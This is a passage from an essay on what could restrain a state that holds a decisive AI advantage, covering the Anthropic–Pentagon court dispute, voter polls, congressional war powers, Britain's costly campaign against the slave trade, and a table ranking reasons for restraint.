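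The courts have partly checked the government. In August Lin ruled that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling protected the company's right to object but gave it no say in how the military uses AI. A Pentagon official then said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The government had designated the company under two separate laws (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, 2026), and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned against that decision in October, and Morse expects the full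 court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Many voters sympathised with Anthropic. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 53% of Americans said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% wanted to require full military access. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

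Voters may be more cautious when they do not fear a rival. In a Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. A complete lead would remove that reason for wanting the weapons. But by then the government would probably already have them, and it could use them without sending its citizens to war.

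Congress might not get a vote either. According to Patell and Guest, the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program. A 2014 bill they examine would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A quick strike by machines might have fallen outside this definition on both counts.

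Voters, courts, companies and officials can still restrain a government after foreign states lose the power to do so, but only if they keep enough power of their own. AI could undermine that power by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Evidence from oil states suggests that a government living on AI income would also have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

### Paying for a principle

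A dominant state might also restrain itself because its people thought domination was wrong. Britain once gave up a great deal for moral reasons. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) study its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867, which they call the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Britain had much to lose, since its ships had carried 52% of the Africans transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar.

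Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and that the campaign cost 1.8% of national income a year. By comparison, the rich countries of the OECD gave an average of 0.23% of their income as untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of Britain's loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trading and supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
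| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

More than four fifths of the total was business that Britain gave up, so the figure depends on estimates of how much trade Britain would otherwise have had. Even so, these losses resemble what a dominant AI power would sacrifice by leaving other countries alone, since it too would mostly be giving up gains it could have taken.

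Britain was also the world's leading naval power, and no stronger state forced it to act. The policy lasted through many changes of government, which is some evidence against the worry that a state's intentions will shift as soon as new people take office.

The reasons the abolitionist campaign lasted are less encouraging for foreigners. Kaufmann and Pape found that the abolitionists, mainly middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, cared less about people overseas than about rooting out sin and corruption in English society. They succeeded at several points because one of the main political factions needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never enough to make a society accept such large sacrifices. An American movement for restraint abroad might therefore do best if it were part of a campaign to limit the government at home,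 and if politicians still needed its votes.

Principle also did not make Britain leave other countries alone. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrols at the peak. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell much more after Brazil outlawed it in 1850, the year of a short war in which Britain coerced Brazil into enforcing a ban. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), the campaign gave rise to a new idea of military intervention on humanitarian grounds.

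The citizens of a state with a decisive AI advantage might sincerely oppose conquest and still want to overthrow a foreign government that was torturing people. Many of those people would welcome it, and the state could intervene like this almost anywhere. But a state confident in its own morality might find something to correct in every country, and nobody could make it stop. Moral commitment protects other states only if it includes respect for their right to make their own choices.

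The wish for legitimacy may provide some of that respect. Leaders often want others to admire them as well as obey them, but they can't learn what people think from approval they have forced. A leading state that wanted honest approval would have to let other countries criticise it without fear, though it would not have to let them keep weapons. This works only on leaders who care whether approval is sincere, and some have seemed content with the forced kind.

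### Doubt about whether the lead is real

The leader might also hold back because it was unsure of its own strength. Only an attack would show whether it had found every enemy submarine, and a rival might be hiding an AI program. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that the most probable date for the Soviets to have one was mid-1953.

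Even a small doubt can matter, as the 1% chance of a nuclear strike did in the opening example. If the leader stands to gain 20 points by trying to dominate but would lose an extra 500 if its lead was not real, the expected loss outweighs the gain once the chance of error is above 4%.

If its lead keeps growing, the leader could reduce this doubt by waiting and collecting more evidence before it acts. Restraint based on doubt would then only postpone domination, although other states could use the time to hide weapons or catch up. Some doubts might last much longer, such as whether the leader's own AI systems would behave in a war as they had in tests.

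Uncertainty about how long the lead will last can also encourage aggression. Ikenberry's insurance argument gives a leader that expects to decline a reason to treat others well. But such a leader could instead use its advantage before it fades, just as a declining state may start a preventive war. Some American officers reasoned this way in the early atomic age. A leader would probably be more tempted to act quickly if it thought it could make its dominance permanent, and would have more reason to make friends if it expected to decline whatever it did.

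### Which reasons need other states to keep some power

The table ranks the reasons by how much they depend on other states' power, from most to least. Doubt ranks near the top because it requires a real possibility that other states are stronger than they look. Generosity that requires little sacrifice is harder to rank because a selfish leader would offer it only out of fear that trying to take more would fail, while a kind leader would not need that fear.

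| Reason for restraint | What other states must keep | Whether it survives a complete lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of preventive war | The ability to attack before the leader is safe | No |
| Doubt about the lead | A chance of hidden strength or of catching up | Until the leader becomes certain |
| Cheap generosity | Some ability to resist, if the leader is selfish | Yes, if the leader cares at least a little about others |
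| Wish for legitimacy | Freedom to criticise | Yes, if the leader wants honest approval |
| Domestic opposition | Nothing | Yes, if citizens and courts can still restrain the government |
| Moral commitment | Nothing | Yes, if it lasts and includes respect for other states' independence |

The reasons most likely to survive are also the ones that other states can influence least. China can build more submarines, but it cannot appoint American judges or decide what American voters believe, and its government would find it hard to predict what they would do in twenty years. It would therefore probably rather keep its submarines than rely on those judges and voters.
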